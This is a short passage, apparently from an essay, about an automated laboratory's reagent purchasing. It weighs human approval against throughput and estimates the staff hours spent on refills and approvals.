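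A fixed list wouldn't fully meet their aim. They want a laboratory that can run varied experiments for many users and bring in new reagents as needed. Any fixed stock would rule out some of those experiments, and sign-off for additions would delay others. However, their design already lets the system ask users questions. If a robot drops a plate, the system may ask the user whether to continue with the rest. It could also ask a named person about a new material while it carries on with other work.

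A laboratory could measure how much the remaining human decisions slow it down by recording whether its idle robots are waiting for approval, delivery, loading, repair or a new plan. If approval accounts for only a small share of the idle time, handing purchasing authority to the planner won't add many experiments.

The same record could cover staff time. If unpacking, recording and loading a refill takes 15 minutes, 1,200 refills take 300 hours a year, on top of the 100 hours spent approving them. Automating both the handling and the approvals would save up to 400 hours a year. People would still spend the 30 hours deciding which new materials to allow.
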